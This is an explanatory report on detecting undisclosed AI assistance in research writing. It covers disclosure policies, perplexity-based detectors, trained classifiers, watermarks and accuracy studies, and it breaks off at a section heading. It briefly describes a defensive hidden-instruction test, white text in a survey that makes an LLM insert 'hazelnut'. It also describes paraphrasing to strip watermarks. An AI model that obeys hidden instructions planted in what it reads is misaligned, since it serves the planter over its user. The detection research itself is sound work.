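# Detecting undisclosed AI assistance in research writing, and how far no-AI pledges can be trusted

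## What counts as undisclosed AI assistance, and why does it matter to research?

Undisclosed AI assistance means using a language model to help write a text, then denying it or not mentioning it where a rule requires disclosure. A language model (LLM) is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that is trained on large amounts of text and writes and edits prose on request. Researchers who run studies, conferences that publish papers and universities that read applications all sometimes need to know that a person wrote a text without one. They can ask writers to promise beforehand not to use one, ask them afterwards whether they did, or look for traces in the text and in the record of how it was written, but each of these methods sometimes fails.

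In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019) studied what happens to a medical finding as people retell it. They took 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each about 2,000 characters long, and paid online workers to shorten them to about 1,000. Other workers cut those summaries to 500 characters, and so on down to 64. For comparison, separate summaries of each length were written directly from the original abstracts. The researchers checked the summaries against a list of facts. For a paper on coffee and mortality, the list included how many men and women took part, how old they were and what the study concluded. Each fact could be kept in full, lose much of its detail, be left out, or be reversed.

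Suppose a worker pastes the abstract into ChatGPT and submits the result. The summary may be excellent, but it is useless to the researchers, who were measuring what people drop and garble when they summarize. It is also worse for the study than a careless answer, which is easy to spot and throw out. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) reused this task in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* to measure AI use among online workers, because it is tedious for a person, easy for an LLM, and useful only when a person does it.

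Most studies that collect writing are less extreme, but the damage is of the same kind. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, point out that LLM answers vary less than human ones and lean towards the dominant patterns in the training data. Mixed into a sample, they pull it towards the middle and hide real differences between people. If the experiment is meant to change how participants think or phrase things, the LLM also obscures the treatment's effect on their answers. AI use by participants who should have worked without it is usually called contamination.

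### Grades of assistance

Pasting the whole task into an LLM is a clear case of AI assistance, but a lot of real use is less clear-cut. A writer may take only ideas from an LLM (a topic, an argument, an outline) and write every sentence alone. Another may write alone and have the LLM correct the grammar. A third may have it reword the draft, which produces AI-edited text, meaning a person's draft in a model's phrasing. In full drafting, the LLM writes AI-generated text from a prompt.

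AI help with wording can be ranked from least to most serious, but help with ideas doesn't fit on the same scale. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) treats who wrote the words and who had the ideas as separate questions, since a person can plan a piece and leave the prose to an LLM, or do the reverse. Its example is a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed of August 2026 by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller, which the commercial detector Pangram flagged as entirely AI-generated. Druckenmiller answered, "Of course I used AI", and the editor of the opinion pages defended the piece by saying that the argument was Druckenmiller's own. Whether that defense is any good depends on which of the two questions a reader cares about, and the editor offered no evidence from the writing process either way.

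An experiment can separate levels of AI assistance by design. *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* (2026) describes four groups: one could use ChatGPT for ideas but had to write all the text, one brought its own ideas and could use ChatGPT only on sentences, one could use it throughout, and one could not use it at all. For the sentence group, the researchers instructed the chatbot to add no new content. Outside a laboratory nobody enforces that limit, and a chatbot asked to "improve this paragraph" can easily add a new point while correcting the grammar.

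Definitions matter most at the border between correcting and rewriting. STM's *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), from the trade association of scholarly publishers, puts spelling and grammar tools in one class when they refine text that people mainly wrote. It puts significant rewriting in another class, together with text generated from a prompt, and gives translation its own. An author who has an LLM thoroughly reword a draft is therefore classed with one who never wrote a draft, which many authors would dispute. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) separates generated text into more categories. Its six steps are fully human writing, AI-assisted completion, and text from a simple prompt, a detailed prompt, a long conversation or a designed multi-step pipeline. These distinctions matter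 because someone who gives an AI two pages of notes contributes far more to the resulting text than someone who types a one-line request.

STM lets each publisher decide what to allow, and institutions' rules also differ. Applicants to graduate programs at Southern Methodist University sign the statement in SMU's *Policy* that they completed the application "without any artificial intelligence (AI) assistance". Caltech's *Undergraduate and Graduate Admissions AI Policy* distinguishes between kinds of help and suggests that applicants ask whether it would be ethical for a trusted adult to do the same task. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had two rules for the reviewers of its 2026 papers and told each reviewer which one to follow.

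| Rule | Ideas | Grammar correction | Rewording | Full drafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMU application | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Caltech essays | Brainstorming questions allowed, outlines forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden where AI wording replaces the applicant's voice | Forbidden |
| ICML reviews, Policy A | Forbidden | Only inadvertent use, through an ordinary checker | Forbidden | Forbidden |
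| ICML reviews, Policy B | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed as polishing | Forbidden |

Conference policies differ on the same use of an LLM. A reviewer who reads a paper, writes 400 words of criticism alone and then asks an LLM to smooth the English is within the rules under Policy B. A colleague at the same conference who does this under Policy A has broken the rules and risks having their own submissions rejected. Another machine learning conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), allows it, but its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires the reviewer to hand over the original version too.

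In *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026) call appropriate use "a relation, not a property", meaning that it depends on the text, how the writer produced it and the rule in force. They also describe a reviewer who pastes a confidential manuscript into a consumer chatbot to get the gist, then writes the whole review by hand. This breaks most conferences' rules, even though every word of the review is human. Anyone who judged by wording alone would clear this review and suspect the polished one.

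### Use, non-disclosure and lying

Using an LLM is not inherently right or wrong. Veselovsky and colleagues warn against equating it with cheating, since some studies might benefit from it. Not mentioning the use is a fault only where someone has a claim to know. In *Examining Student and Teacher Perspectives on Undisclosed Use of Generative AI*, Adnin, Pandkar and colleagues (2025) apply the word "undisclosed" to any content that students create with AI without revealing the help to the people concerned. The narrower definition at the top of this section requires a denial or a broken disclosure rule, because otherwise it would include anyone who corrected punctuation with ChatGPT and didn't mention it.

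Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of secrecy in *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)*. In passive non-disclosure, writers don't volunteer that they used AI but answer honestly if asked. In active concealment, they hide it even when asked. Asking writers directly therefore reveals only passive non-disclosure.

Concealing AI assistance by giving a false answer is lying in the ordinary sense. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement one believes to be false to another person, with the intention that this person believe it.

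Silence is not a lie under this definition, however misleading it is. Some philosophers and psychologists disagree and count withholding information with intent to deceive as lying. Even in the traditional view, silence can be a statement if everyone has agreed in advance what it means. The encyclopedia cites a Californian juror who was guilty of perjury because he didn't raise his hand in answer to questions, which counted as a "no". A blank disclosure section would work the same way if the instructions stated that blank means no AI use. Without such an instruction, a blank might mean the author forgot.

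People can give false answers about AI use without lying. Someone who ran a text through an LLM-based grammar checker and sincerely thinks of it as a spellchecker will answer "no" when asked about AI. Vague questions therefore produce false self-reports from honest people, so the gap between reported and actual use doesn't show how many people lied.

Someone who sincerely pledges not to use AI and later opens ChatGPT has broken a promise but did not lie when signing. The SMU statement is on the last page of the application and covers work already done, so an applicant who knowingly used AI lies by signing it. The same paragraph also contains a pledge, in which the applicant promises to behave likewise in any later interview.

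### Who asks, and what they want to protect

The people in the medical-abstract case are study participants. Prolific, a platform through which researchers recruit paid participants, tells them in *Can I use AI assistance tools in my submission?* not to use AI tools unless the researcher asks them to. Researchers often add their own request in individual studies. The participants' honesty matters only because the data depend on it.

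Conference and journal rules for reviewers aim to prevent delegated judgment and leaked manuscripts, so Policy B lets reviewers use an LLM to explain a paper's background but not to identify its weaknesses. Rules for authors tend to focus on responsibility and disclosure, and few ban LLMs outright. NeurIPS (2026), another large machine learning conference, was stricter, requiring substantially human-written papers in its track for position papers (papers that argue for a view). The track's chairs argued that AI-generated text is often slick and can drift from what the authors meant.

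Applicants and students sign statements for readers who want to learn about them. These statements vary more in wording than in purpose. Penn Admissions' *Integrity and AI Use in the Admissions Process* has applicants certify that the application is their own work, and mentions AI tools alongside thesauruses and counselors. An essay with AI-corrected commas would seem to be allowed there but would clearly breach the SMU statement. Outright bans are less common once students are enrolled. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026), a review of 55 policy documents, describes most of them as permitting generative AI under conditions.

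### The evidence, and how to count its errors

There are five kinds of evidence about whether a writer used AI. A no-AI pledge is a statement, made before writing, that the writer will not use AI tools. A self-report is the writer's own answer afterwards. Veselovsky and colleagues asked participants whether they had used tools like ChatGPT, and assured them they would be paid whatever they answered. A practiced human reader can judge the text itself, as can a detector, a program that estimates from the text alone whether an LLM wrote it. A process record is a log of the writing, such as keystrokes, pastes, timing and revisions. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* uses a tool that flags people who paste text or press far too few keys for the length of their answer. A hidden-instruction test plants an instruction that people cannot see but an LLM can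 read. Rilla and colleagues hid one in white text in a survey, so that the irrelevant word "hazelnut" in an answer revealed the LLM.

Any such test, whatever it looks at, ends in a flag (the verdict that a text is AI-written) or no flag, and it can be wrong in both directions. Suppose 100 people hand in a text, 20 of them used an LLM to write it, and a detector gives these invented results:

| | AI-written | Human-written | Total |
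|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Prevalence is the share of the whole group that used AI, here 20 of 100, or 20%. The detection rate is the share of AI-written texts that the test flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the test flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%.

A false positive rate of 10% means that 10% of innocent writers are flagged, not that 10% of the flags are wrong. In this table, 8 of the 24 flags are wrong, which is a third. The share of flagged texts, 24%, also differs from the prevalence, because it includes 8 innocent writers and leaves out 4 guilty ones. In practice, only the right-hand column is visible.

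Filling in the table also requires deciding where to put AI-edited text. Veselovsky and colleagues, for example, ask whether text written with the help of a spellchecker is "synthetic". Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia would decide by the rule in force, since they define a false positive as a flag on work that the rule permits. By that definition, a flag on an LLM-polished review is correct under ICML's Policy A but an error under Policy B, even though the detector was right that an LLM had supplied the phrasing.

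## How do detection programs tell AI text from human text?

A detector's only evidence is the wording of the text. Until about 2024, many methods measured how predictable that wording was to a language model. The leading detectors in late 2026 are mostly neural networks that companies have trained on large collections of human and AI writing. Watermarking instead relies on a signal that the company running the LLM hides in the text as the model generates it.

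### Perplexity

An LLM produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and picks one, usually one of the more likely ones. Anyone with access to these probabilities can also run the model over an existing text and look up how likely each word was.

Multiplying those probabilities gives the probability of the whole text, but after a few sentences the product is unmanageably small, so researchers add up logarithms instead. A word with probability 0.5 has a log-probability of −0.69, and a word with probability 0.001 has a log-probability of −6.91. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, define the log-perplexity of a text as the average of these numbers with the sign reversed:

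$$\log \mathrm{PPL} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here L is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to token i, given the tokens before it. Perplexity is e raised to the power of this average.

Suppose two writers each continue a sentence that begins "The patients", and a model gives their words these invented probabilities:

| Continuation | Probability of each word | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
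|---|---|---|---|
| responded well to treatment | 0.10, 0.40, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.15 | 3.2 |
| grumbled but mostly improved | 0.001, 0.10, 0.02, 0.05 | 4.03 | 56 |

In the first row, the four logarithms are −2.30, −0.92, −0.69 and −0.69, which add up to about −4.6. Dividing by four and dropping the minus sign gives 1.15, and raising e to that power gives a perplexity of about 3.2. This means that predicting each word was, on average, about as hard as guessing among three equally likely words. In the second row, it was as hard as guessing among 56.

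LLM output tends to have low perplexity because the model picks likely words, and because much of its training consists of lowering perplexity. People choose unlikely words more often. The simplest detector therefore computes a text's perplexity and flags anything below a cut-off. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of this as the most common way to detect AI text without training a separate classifier. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) reports that the first version of GPTZero, a commercial detector, combined perplexity with "burstiness", the variation in perplexity across a text.

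The weakness of this approach is that the detector doesn't have the prompt. Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist and got a paragraph about "Dr. Capy Cosmos". That paragraph is quite predictable given the request, but without it "capybara" and "astrophysics" make a very unlikely pair, so the perplexity is high and the text passes as human.

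### DetectGPT and Binoculars

DetectGPT compares a text with slightly altered versions of itself. Mitchell and colleagues expected an LLM's output to sit near a local peak of probability, meaning that the model has already chosen wording it rates as more likely than the close alternatives. Almost any small change should then make the text less probable. A person's wording has no such special position, so a small change could move its probability either way. The test has three steps:

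1. A second language model, T5, rewrites the passage many times (100 in the researchers' trial of the idea). For each rewrite, the program blanks out random two-word stretches until 15% of the words are gone, and T5 fills the gaps.
2. The suspected source model calculates the log-probability of the original and of every rewrite.
3. The program subtracts the rewrites' average from the original's log-probability, then divides by the standard deviation of the rewrites. It flags the passage if the result is above a threshold.

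Suppose a passage has a log-probability of −120, and its rewrites average −132 with a standard deviation of 4. The passage is 3 standard deviations above that average, which suggests a machine wrote it. Another passage has a log-probability of −180, and its rewrites average −179 with the same standard deviation. It is 0.25 standard deviations below the average, which suggests a person wrote it. The second passage is far less probable overall, but that doesn't affect the result, because the method compares each passage only with its own rewrites.

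Hans and colleagues report that DetectGPT narrowly missed the capybara text, scoring it 0.14 against a threshold of 0.17, although this method should have helped there. The method is also slow, since every passage needs a hundred rewrites, and it was designed for testers who can get word probabilities from the suspected model. ChatGPT didn't provide them, so testers had to substitute another model. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) removed the rewriting step and instead compares the words of the passage with alternatives that a model would have offered in the same positions.

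Binoculars uses two closely related models and no rewrites. Hans and colleagues chose Falcon-7B and a version of it trained to follow instructions. The score is a ratio:

$$B = \frac{\log \mathrm{PPL}_{M_1}}{\log \mathrm{X\text{-}PPL}_{M_1,M_2}}$$

The numerator of the Binoculars score is the log-perplexity of the actual words under one model. The denominator is the cross-perplexity, which measures how unlikely one model's predictions for each position are, on average, according to the other model. This is a baseline for how unpredictable a machine's wording would be at the same points in the text. A strange topic raises both numbers, so dividing one by the other cancels much of the effect. Human texts average about 1, machine texts score lower, and the method flags texts that score below 0.901. The capybara paragraph had a higher perplexity than the average for either human or machine text,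 but it scored 0.73, so the method correctly flagged it as machine-written.

Binoculars can still mistake human text for AI text when an LLM would be likely to produce the same wording. The US Constitution appears so often in training data that models have largely memorized it. It scored 0.76, the most machine-like result among the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried, and two others also fell on the machine side of the cut-off. DetectGPT has the same weakness in principle, because changing a few words of a memorized text also makes it less probable. Hans and colleagues consider the result consistent with what Binoculars measures, which is how likely a similar model is to generate the text. Binoculars also scores random strings of tokens as strongly human, because an LLM would be unlikely to write them.

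Few research texts are famous enough for a model to memorize, but much research prose is formulaic. "All participants gave written informed consent" has very low perplexity whether a person or a model wrote it. Simple vocabulary can also lower perplexity, and Emi and Spero suggest this as a possible reason why early commercial detectors so often flagged essays by non-native English speakers.

### Trained classifiers

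Emi and Spero work at Pangram Labs, which sells the detector Pangram. They expected perplexity methods to fail as LLMs improved, because probabilities from a small, older model are a poor guide to the word choices of a much more capable one. They therefore built Pangram as a classifier, a type of neural network trained on texts labelled "human" or "AI". Without being given a list of features to look for, the network adjusts its internal settings until its answers match the labels.

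OpenAI released a detector for GPT-2 in 2019 (*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, 2026) and withdrew a later classifier in 2023 because of its low accuracy. Detectors depend heavily on their training data, and Emi and Spero attribute Pangram's advantage over its rivals mainly to their data and training procedure.

The starting pool was about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, when little AI text was in circulation. It included 15 million reviews and 3 million scientific papers, but only 23,000 pieces of student writing.

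The AI half of the data needs more care, because if it consisted of whatever LLMs write on request, the classifier might learn that AI texts are about 500 words long, or that they are usually about technology and society. Pangram Labs therefore has an LLM write a "synthetic mirror" of each human text, on the same topic and at about the same length. For a review, the prompt contains the star rating, the name of the business and the word count. For a student essay, the LLM proposes a title for the original and then writes a new essay under that title. In a harder version, the LLM continues the opening of the human text, which pushes it towards the writer's style. The company also removes giveaways such as "Sure, here is an essay", because otherwise the classifier would rely on those.

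In *How do we know if writing is AI?*, the economist Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) compares a human passage with an AI version. He gave an LLM the title of an economics paper on citizens' complaints and pollution in China, the name of the section and the first 60 words of a passage, and asked for about 550 more words in the same scholarly style. One continuation discusses in general terms how complaints might distort the allocation of regulators' attention. The other describes an experiment in which, in 60% of the cities, 95% of the monitored firms were in the treatment groups. He invites readers to guess which is human, and the specific numbers are a strong hint that it is the second. Because the topic and opening are identical, any difference between the passages must come from how they continue.

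The next step is to retrain the classifier on its errors. Emi and Spero found that adding more random examples soon stopped helping, since most texts are easy to classify and the network learns almost nothing from them. They started with 40,000 examples for each type of text, then ran the trained classifier over the rest of the human pool and collected the texts it wrongly labeled as AI. They added up to 10,000 of these per type, along with a new AI mirror of each one, and trained again. Without the mirrors, the classifier could learn to label everything resembling the hard human texts as human. The researchers repeated the cycle until the classifier stopped improving, and kept about 4 million human documents out of the process to measure false positives. They couldn't do this for student writing because they had too few examples.

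Some differences between AI and human text are easy to see. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found that "notably" was 27 times as common in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" about 21 times as common. A classifier that processes the raw text can detect such words, while 14 hand-chosen style measures missed them. Most of what a classifier uses is harder to describe. Pangram has published a visualization in which human and AI documents separate gradually as they pass through the network's layers, but it does not explain why a particular text was flagged.

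The main weakness of classifiers is that they do worse on writing unlike their training data. Thorat (2026), in *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026*, takes this as a sign that they have partly learned quirks of particular datasets. Combining more datasets doesn't always fix this, and Thorat notes that it can even encourage a classifier to rely on shortcuts. New LLMs cause a similar problem, so companies have to keep retraining. Pangram (2026) released version 3.3 of its detector in May 2026, partly to catch more text from Claude 4.7 and GPT-5.4.

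Research papers usually come as PDFs, but the detector needs plain text, and converting them can scramble equations or introduce stray symbols. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) points out that Pangram's documentation for version 4.1 warns about this and excludes reference lists and AI translations from the detector's scope. Anyone checking a paper should therefore remove the bibliography and look over the extracted text first.

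### Windows, scores and flags

A long document may be partly human and partly AI, so detectors usually divide it into windows and score each one. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used a version of Pangram that scored short articles in one pass and moved a sliding window over longer ones. For example, a 300-word window that moves forward 150 words at a time covers words 1 to 300, then 151 to 450, then 301 to 600. A pasted paragraph that runs from word 260 to word 340 is split between the first and third windows but lies entirely inside the second. Pangram 3.0 also classifies each segment in the context of the whole document (Pangram, 2025).

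There is no standard way to combine the results from each window into a result for the whole text. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) calculated the percentage of a book's windows that Pangram labelled as anything other than human. It classed a book at zero as having no AI text, one with up to 25% as having light AI text, and anything above that as having substantial AI text. Goldsmith-Pinkham also reports how many economics papers have at least one 300-word window that Pangram classified as AI, which is a much easier condition to meet. A 9,000-word paper contains 30 such windows. If each had an independent 1% chance of a wrong flag (an invented figure), about 26% of entirely human papers of that length would meet the condition. A figure such as "30% AI" describes the detector's output and may not match the share of words that came from an LLM.

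The classifier gives each window a score, which is converted into a label using one or more thresholds. The open detector *Vanguard*, built for a 2026 detection contest, scores text from 0 to 1 and by default labels anything above 0.5 as AI. Pangram 3.3 has cut-offs at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The Pangram 3.0 announcement lists four categories: fully human-written, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted and fully AI-generated.

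A threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary. A more careful way to choose one starts with texts that are certainly human, such as 1,000 theses from 2015. If ten of them score above 0.82, a cut-off at 0.82 gives a false positive rate of 1%. Raising it to 0.95 might clear eight of those ten theses, but it would also miss every AI-written thesis that scores between 0.82 and 0.95. The rate applies only to texts like those used to set the cut-off, which could give a very different rate on 200-word survey answers.

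Pangram sets its cut-offs high to avoid false accusations, which makes it miss more AI text. *SnapJudge* (2026), which presents a detector for mathematical papers, compared Pangram 4's own labels with the flags produced by applying a looser cut-off to the same scores. The looser cut-off caught many more AI-written proofs. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia object that a vendor, institution or individual user picks the threshold, usually without stating how it relates to the rule they want to enforce.

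### How much did an LLM change?

Yes-or-no detectors work badly on drafts that an LLM has polished. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between two kinds of mixed text. If a person writes one paragraph and an LLM writes the next, each word has a single author, and a program can look for the boundary. If an LLM rewords the person's paragraph, every sentence mixes the person's ideas with the model's phrasing. There is no boundary to find, so EditLens instead estimates how much the LLM changed the text.

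Training such a program requires texts with a known amount of editing. Thai and colleagues took human texts from before the spread of LLMs and had three models edit them, using 303 instructions that ranged from fixing mistakes to substantial rewriting. They then measured how much each text had changed, on a scale from 0 to 1, in two ways. The first used an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how far apart the lists for the original and edited versions were. The second counted how many phrases in the edited version had a close match in the original.

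The program then had to predict this number from the edited text alone, since a journal or a teacher rarely has the original draft. To check the measures, three people with a lot of exposure to AI writing chose the more heavily edited text in each of 100 pairs. Their choices agreed moderately well with both measures.

EditLens, a detection program, scores a text from 0 to 1. A score near 0 suggests an untouched human text, and a score near 1 suggests that an LLM wrote all of it. Two thresholds can divide the scale into human, AI-edited and AI-generated text. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint* set them at 0.16 and 0.63 for one version of EditLens.

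Several results suggest that the EditLens score tracks AI phrasing rather than editing in general. LLM editing raised the score of human text by 0.38 on average but barely changed the score of text an LLM had written. Editing by human experts usually lowered the score of AI text. Among the standard commands in the writing assistant Grammarly, "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, while "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" produced the highest. EditLens has no access to the original text, so it estimates the score from how much editing similar-looking texts had received. A person who writes like a polished LLM draft could therefore get a high score without any AI help.

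Pangram has used this technology since version 3.0. Emi, Thai and colleagues (2026) describe *Pangram 3.1* as a transformer (the type of neural network behind LLMs) adapted to classify text.

Two documents can get the same overall score even if an LLM edited them very differently. *MixDetect* (2026) therefore scores each word, and measures separately how much of the text an LLM edited and how heavily it did so. Multiplying the two gives the overall amount. Suppose an LLM edited 30% of one essay at an intensity of 0.8, and 80% of another at an intensity of 0.3. Both score 0.24, but the first writer may have had a few paragraphs rewritten, while the second may have had the grammar smoothed throughout. This difference matters under a rule like ICML's Policy B, which allows polishing but forbids drafting.

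### Who leads now

Trained classifiers were still the main standard of comparison in autumn 2026. SnapJudge calls Pangram 4 the state of the art, and its own alternative is also a trained detector, which works from an image of the page to keep equations intact.

General-purpose LLMs can also act as detectors without special training for the task. A user pastes in a text and asks whether a person or an AI wrote it. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) found that the strongest models now compete with Pangram 4.1 when used this way. The researchers also checked whether the models were relying on dates, since a document that mentions only events from 2015 is probably human. Changing every year to 2026 in 190 documents that contained years made no real difference to the models' predictions.

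### Watermarks

Unlike the accidental differences that all of these methods look for, a watermark is added deliberately. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme that is still a standard example, and *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) uses it to study watermark detection.

Before the model picks each token, the program uses a fixed formula on the previous token to split the whole vocabulary into a random-looking "green list" and "red list". In the simplest version, the model may only pick green tokens, so it can't write "Obama" after "Barack" if "Obama" happens to be red. The practical version instead adds a fixed bonus to the scores of green tokens. The bonus tips the choice towards green when many words would do, but is too small to change it when only one word fits. Readers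 don't notice because the lists change with every token.

To test a text, a program uses the same formula to rebuild the lists and counts the green tokens. Someone who doesn't know the lists will land on green about as often as chance predicts. If the text has T tokens, G of them are green, and each green list contains a share γ of the vocabulary, the test statistic is:

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

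In a 200-token text with half the vocabulary green each time, chance predicts 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. Kirchenbauer and colleagues require z, the number of standard deviations above the expected count, to be greater than 4, which here means at least 129 green tokens. An unmarked text should reach that by luck about 3 times in 100,000. Their watermarked passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, for a z of about 8.4. The calculation assumes that each token is independent, so repeating the same phrase many times could produce a misleading count. Counting each repeated pair of words only once fixes this.

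The watermark survives moderate editing. In a text of 1,000 green tokens, a person who knows the lists and changes 200 tokens can turn at most 400 red, because each change also alters the list for the next token. The remaining 600 still give a z of 6.3. Having another LLM paraphrase the whole text removes the watermark much more effectively, and Emi and Spero cite studies in which this easily defeated watermarks. Very predictable text is hard to mark, and text with light grammar corrections should be too, since a model that mostly copies a writer's sentences has few free choices for the bonus to influence.

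Unlike a classifier's false positive rate, a watermark's can be calculated mathematically and doesn't depend on whether the training data resembled the writer's prose. But a watermark works only if the company running the model adds it during generation. Checking for one also requires the formula for the lists, which the company can publish or keep private while offering its own checking service. A writer can avoid watermarks by switching to a chatbot that doesn't add them or running an open model on their own computer, so a missing watermark isn't evidence that a person wrote the text.

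OpenAI had not publicly released a watermarking tool as of July 2026, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*. The company said it was concerned that such a tool might stigmatize AI use among people who rely on it to improve their writing, such as non-native English speakers.

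## How accurate are detectors, expert readers and AI models on research writing?

To measure a detector's errors, researchers need texts whose origin is certain. They usually take human texts from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, have LLMs write counterparts, and count the mistakes in each group. In these tests, the best detectors of 2025 and 2026 almost never flagged text a person wrote alone, and they caught nearly everything an LLM wrote from scratch. They did much worse when an LLM had reworded a person's draft, and somewhat worse on texts of a few dozen words.

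### Unaided human writing and full AI drafting

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages in six genres: novels, résumés, news, blogs, Amazon reviews and restaurant reviews. Four LLMs, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, each produced a matching set with similar content and length. The two economists ran everything through three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and an open baseline, OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector. With a cut-off of 0.5, the results were:

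| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed, lowest and highest of the four LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| Open baseline | 95% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

The baseline missed few AI texts only because it flagged almost everything, including human writing. Pangram's zero false positives are impressive but don't prove that it never flags human writing. A detector that wrongly flags 0.15% of human texts would still have a one-in-20 chance of flagging none in a sample of 1,992.

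A cut-off of 0.5 means something different for each detector, so Jabarian and Imas also compared them under a "policy cap". The user sets a maximum false positive rate, and each detector gets a cut-off that keeps it within that limit. With a cap of 0.5%, Pangram missed at most 0.35% of the AI passages from any of the four LLMs, and Originality.ai missed between 1% and 23%. GPTZero could meet the cap only by flagging nothing. Its false positive rate was 0.7% at every cut-off from 0.1 to 0.9, which suggests that it gives nearly every text a score close to 0 or 1.

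Errors were more common in shorter texts. The novel excerpts averaged nearly 1,000 words and the Amazon reviews about 80. Among human-written texts, with the best cut-off for each genre, Pangram flagged 0.5% of the Amazon reviews and 0.75% of the restaurant reviews, but no novel excerpts or résumés. These rates are optimistic because Jabarian and Imas chose the cut-offs using the same texts they tested on. The best cut-off for restaurant reviews was 0.002, which nobody would choose without knowing which reviews were AI-written.

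They also looked separately at passages under 50 words, the length of many open-ended survey answers. Pangram flagged 1.9% of the human Amazon reviews and 2.5% of the human restaurant reviews in this group, and GPTZero flagged about 3% of each. Pangram's worst result was missing 22% of the news snippets by Claude Opus 4, but the percentages imply that this was only two of nine. Originality.ai rejected some passages as too short, so the researchers dropped it from this comparison. Some of the AI snippets were also odd. Claude Sonnet 4's counterpart to a blogger's joke, for example, was a refusal to write jokes that could hurt people with dwarfism, which should be easy for a detector to flag.

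Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested AI detectors on 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Of these, 306 came from 2013 to 2015 and the rest from 2023 to 2025. The researchers also had Gemini 3 Flash write a new abstract for each paper from the body of the article. With a cut-off of 0.5, neither Pangram 3.2 nor GPTZero flagged any of the 306 older originals. Pangram caught 97% of Gemini's abstracts for these older papers, and GPTZero caught 84%.

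Results were similar for peer reviews. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, started with 3,499 reviews from machine learning and language-processing conferences, all from 2017 or earlier. They had several LLMs review the same papers with varying amounts of human input, which brought the collection to 50,156 reviews. Pangram 3.0 flagged none of the human reviews, and GPTZero flagged 1%. When newer LLMs such as GPT-5 wrote reviews from the paper and the conference's guidelines, Pangram labeled at least 97% of them as AI and GPTZero about 96%.

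The open methods based on word probabilities did badly. Fast-DetectGPT caught every review that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 wrote from a basic prompt, but only about 70% of those by newer models. Binoculars caught about half of the first group and 22% of the second. Emi and Spero had predicted roughly this, arguing that such methods would fail as LLMs improved. These methods work less well without the prompt, but the prompt for a review probably contains the paper, which the conference has. Saha and colleagues therefore tried giving Fast-DetectGPT the paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion. This raised its detection rate on the basic prompts only from 72% to 75%, and raised the share of merely polished human reviews that it flagged from 4.6% to 9.5%.

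Saha and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the clean results on human text. The human reviews in their study come from a public data set that the commercial detectors may have trained on, and a detector is unlikely to flag a text it has already seen labeled "human." The passages that Jabarian and Imas used also come from public collections. Pangram estimates that its detector wrongly flags about one in 10,000 human texts in general. Although that figure is the company's own, it at least suggests that the clean results aren't a fluke.

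The newer abstracts in the study by Karr and colleagues are harder to interpret. Pangram flagged 15% of the originals from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 9%. Pangram flagged only 2% of the chemistry abstracts but 27% of those in theology. Karr and colleagues decline to call the flags false positives, because nobody knows which authors used an LLM, but they still describe the detectors' errors as following a pattern by discipline. Their older sample suggests otherwise. If theological prose by itself caused the flags, the detectors should also have flagged some of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and they flagged none. Real AI use is a simpler explanation for most of the newer flags, although authors may also have started to write more like the LLM text they read.

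### Drafts that an LLM has reworded

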